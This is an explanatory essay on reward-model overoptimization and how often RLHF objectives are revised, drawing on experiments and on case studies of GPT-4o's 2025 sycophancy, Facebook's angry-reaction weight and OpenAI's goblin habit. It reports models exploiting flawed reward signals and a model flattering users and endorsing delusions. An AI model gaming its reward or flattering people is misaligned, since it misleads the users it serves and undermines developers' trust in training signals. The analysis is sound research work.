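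A safe distance for one training method may be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. The safe distance should also depend on how many judgements people have provided, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for that relationship. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that researchers have often taken the reward model as given, without asking how much divergence its training data can support, which for language models amounts to asking how large the safe radius is.

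### What the curve predicts for revision

Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies for iterated RLHF. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model in each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes $(d/k)\big(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k)\big)$, and the total is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

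The last term is the benefit of revision. To illustrate how large it might be, we set $\alpha = 0.33$ and $\beta = 0.1$ so that a single round peaks at a distance of about 10.

| Number of rounds | Gold reward at a total distance of 10 | Gold reward at a total distance of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 5.6 |

With one round, increasing the distance from 10 to 27 loses everything the policy had gained, but with two or more rounds the longer distance is better. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the gain, so each extra round adds less than the one before, though it still needs a new set of judgements.

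The formula cannot hold for very short rounds, because the predicted reward would then be unlimited. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail below some minimum distance, and left both that distance and their assumptions for others to test. Revision also does not reduce the part of the error that $\alpha$ captures, such as random noise in the reward model.

### Early use of regular revision

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) revised their model's objective in rounds. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they typically worked in weekly cycles, with crowdworkers talking to the newest models and supplying new comparisons. They trained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the last one. They also gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once,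 which made the new data more varied.

The iterated model did better than an earlier one trained on a fixed dataset. Bai and colleagues warn that this comparison was not entirely fair, because the iterated model had about 20% more data and better training settings. Crowdworkers also compared snapshots from two training runs and preferred the policy trained on data from several rounds. This is good evidence that fresh data helps, but it does not show whether weekly updates worked better than daily or monthly ones would have.

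### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied how overoptimization changes when developers repeat RLHF in rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human. In each of four rounds, the larger reward model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a much smaller reward model learned from its choices, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues ran most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds and one with four.

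In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, and it ended below zero. By comparison, picking the best of 60,000 responses moves a policy only about 10 nats. Averaged over a response of the maximum length, 256 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time), 200 nats is still about 0.8 per token.

By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original policy kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. The reward model also matched the judge more closely by then. Training it on the comparisons from every round gave the best results, especially for policies between 50 and 200 nats from the original.

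Part of this improvement comes from more data, since the pooled dataset was four times as large by the last round. But the policies also improved greatly when Wolf and colleagues kept the amount of data constant, either by using only the newest comparisons or by sampling from all rounds. Judgements of the policy's recent responses therefore seem more useful than the same number of judgements of its original responses.

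The first-round collapse may make revision look more valuable than it would be for a developer with plenty of data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and Wolf and colleagues' first round had only 1,000. The two teams used different models, so the threshold may not be exactly the same.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. How each round began made a large difference:

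- **Restarting from the original policy** was the most robust choice. It also limited how much the policy could gain, because each round discarded the training before it.
- **Continuing from the last policy** failed. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues put this down to prolonged training having narrowed the range of responses, which leaves later training with few alternatives to reinforce.
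- **Starting from a blend** of the last round's starting and finishing policies gave steady gains on average, but did not rescue the runs with the worst overoptimization. It worked better with a larger reward model.

A better reward model could not repair a policy that had already moved too far from the original, although the policy could in principle have returned. In training, the developer can work around this by reloading the original policy.

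Wolf and colleagues used 6,000 training steps in every round, so any conclusion about the effect of step size is an inference. It is reasonable to infer that shorter rounds would have helped when training continued from the last policy, because each round could have ended before the collapse. Wolf and colleagues also stress early stopping for policies that do not restart. A direct test would compare their four rounds of 6,000 steps with, for example, twenty-four rounds of 1,000, using the same total number of comparisons.

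These results do not refute the prediction from Gao and colleagues' formula, which is about dividing a fixed distance into shorter rounds. Wolf and colleagues instead added rounds of the same length. When they restarted training, the distances did not add up as the formula assumes. When they continued it, each new round started from a policy that the previous one had already damaged.

Repeated retraining might not settle on a good policy even with shorter rounds. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change which policy scores best on it. The usual proofs that repeated retraining converges assume this does not happen, so they do not cover iterated RLHF.

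### Experiments that vary the interval

Many recent methods update the reward model and the policy together, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes. Fewer experiments compare different update intervals.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model using human choices simulated by a much larger reward model, and compared three schedules: no revision, a revision after every 25,600 choices, and a revision after every 64. With the same number of choices, both schedules with revision did much better than the one without. Their best method, which also selected which responses to ask about, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance reached with 200,000 choices and no revision.

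Asghari and colleagues write that periodic revision improves performance more as the period gets shorter. This agrees with the step-size condition, but they report results for only one period. Their most frequent schedule also continues from the current models instead of retraining them from scratch, and it selects some of its training examples by their estimated reward. The interval may therefore explain only part of the difference in performance between it and the periodic schedule.

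Asghari and colleagues also report that earlier methods with very frequent revision "tank" after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each update smaller, only delays this and reduces performance. They prevented it by adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal. Keeping the proxy up to date and the steps short was not enough, because the training rule also had to change.

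According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), standard RLHF may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data, because training moves the policy away from the responses that the reward model learned from. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so the proposed method corrects it in rounds, without new judgements. The policy reaches a higher final reward than under standard RLHF, which stagnates. This suggests that developers can get some of the benefit of revision by making better use of old judgements, although the method is not a revision in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, because nobody inspects the new responses.

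*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the reward model fixed and varies how often it replaces the reference policy from which KL divergence is measured. Over 1,500 training steps, replacing it less often gave a better gold reward for a given divergence. Each replacement lets the trained policy move further under the same proxy, so frequent replacement is not a substitute for revising the reward model.

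A review can also come too soon to detect a problem. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a system that predicts how learning from a new experience would change its policy, and rejects the experience if its current reward model scores the changed policy lower. When the comparison covered only one training step, it slowed the system's exploitation of errors in its reward but did not reliably prevent it. The behaviour changed only after the system's value estimates had shifted in favour of the exploit, and by then the reward model also scored it favourably. The reviewer here is the system's own reward model, which can drift along with the policy. A human with stable judgement would not drift in this way, but could still see nothing unusual after a very short step.

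None of these experiments varies how far the policy moves per round while keeping the number of fresh judgements and the total amount of training the same. The evidence for revising the objective at all is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular interval between revisions.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

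The update changed the objective. Among other things, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The neglected attribute was honesty towards the user, including a willingness to disagree. The primary signal still rewarded it to some extent, so it was not strictly missing from the objective. The error was more like the wrong exchange rates that Cross and colleagues describe. OpenAI had added users' satisfaction with a response, which people do value, and had given it too much weight.

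OpenAI's account does not quantify how far the behaviour moved. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model supported even outright delusions and destructive ideas. A great many people were exposed, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Roughly five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback.

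OpenAI had reviewed the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. A small trial is a sensible precaution, but this one relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, namely whether users liked the responses, so it missed the same problem.

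In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state moves gradually between revisions, but a software release replaces the old policy within a day or so. OpenAI's frequent monitoring after the release shortened the time that users spent with the bad version, but it did not make the change in the policy any smaller. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update, and one of its conclusions was that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

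OpenAI could reverse the change to the model because it still had the old version, but people may not have been able to reverse decisions they had made on the model's advice during those days.

### Facebook's feed, from 2018

Facebook took years to correct a similar mistake. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to the US Congress.

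In 2017, engagement on Facebook was falling. The company decided to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", according to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The metric gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and accounted for how the people involved knew each other. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the stated aim was to favour personal connections over viral news and videos.

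Facebook built the first version of the metric in just over a month and launched it in early 2018. In an internal note of 21 December 2017, quoted by CNN Business, someone at Facebook asked how anyone could use rigorous research to set the weights in so little time. Facebook's spokeswoman replied that the company had tested various versions and had based the metric on considerable research. She said it was not a "sea change", because likes, comments and shares had already counted.

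The weight on emoji reactions is the best-documented part of the objective. From 2017, Facebook counted an angry reaction five times as much as a like. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports an employee's warning that this could favour controversial posts and let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight to four. By 2019, its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook later set the weight to zero, after promoting such posts for about three years.

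The ranking score therefore left out the accuracy and civility of what people read. Employees had foreseen part of the problem, so the delay was not simply a failure to think of these attributes. These reports give no overall figure for how much the feed changed, but according to Nieman Lab (2021), company data scientists found that users received less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence once the angry reaction no longer counted toward the score.

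*Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post summarizing the press coverage, reports that engagement did not fall as a result. If that is right, the weight on anger was wasteful in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, because it made the feed worse for users without giving the company any more engagement. Removing it should then have been an easy decision at any point in those three years.

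Facebook also tried to demote bad posts without changing the objective, which worked poorly for the highest-scoring ones. Nieman Lab describes a rule that could cut a post's score in half. Some posts scored as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of a user's feed even at half their score. Extreme scores made this correction ineffective, much as they make a KL limit ineffective in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

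Facebook revised its objective several times before 2018. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts that the company first favoured updates from friends, then likes and clicks. This led to a lot of clickbait, so the company promoted professional news media. These revisions resemble the loop in the model, since the company adopted a new proxy in response to damage from the last one. However, it did not fully correct its treatment of angry reactions until long after the warning signs appeared.

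One reason may be that the people who could revise the objective did not suffer most from it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a single human bears the losses and controls the proxy. At Facebook, the company controlled the ranking and users saw the resulting posts. Cameron and colleagues quote an employee who wrote that usage and engagement drop immediately wherever the company disables ranking. Facebook could therefore send OFF, but doing so would hurt its business.

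The documents support the claim that Facebook's 2018 objective promoted bad content and that changing a weight reduced it, but they do not show how much of the wider division in society the objective caused. The News Media Alliance cites internal memos in which misinformation, toxicity and violent content were reported to be unusually common among reshared posts. The Alliance is a trade body with its own interest in the dispute. Facebook's spokesman replied that divisions in society had been growing for decades before such platforms existed.

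Facebook could reverse the weight at any time, and the feed's content improved when it did, but the reversal could not undo the effects of what people had already read and shared over three years.

### A correction that came one model too late

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures. The habit did little harm, but OpenAI traced it unusually well. One reward signal, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, had accidentally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem.

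OpenAI first saw clearly that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often in November 2025, after it had released GPT-5.1. Mentions were up 175%. The rise did not seem alarming, and the company found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward signal from training, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone knew the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI then added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its programming tool.

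The objective did not account for whether a metaphor suited the conversation. The habit was reversible, but as with other damage that shows late, the correction came only after the system had taken another step, in this case an entire new model.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where OpenAI had rewarded it. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI had also reused some of its models' responses as training examples, and it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5.

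Restarting from the original policy, the strategy that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, removes past mistakes only if that policy does not already contain them. Developers can carry an old error into a new starting policy by training it on responses from earlier models. OpenAI therefore had to filter the training data as well as remove the reward.
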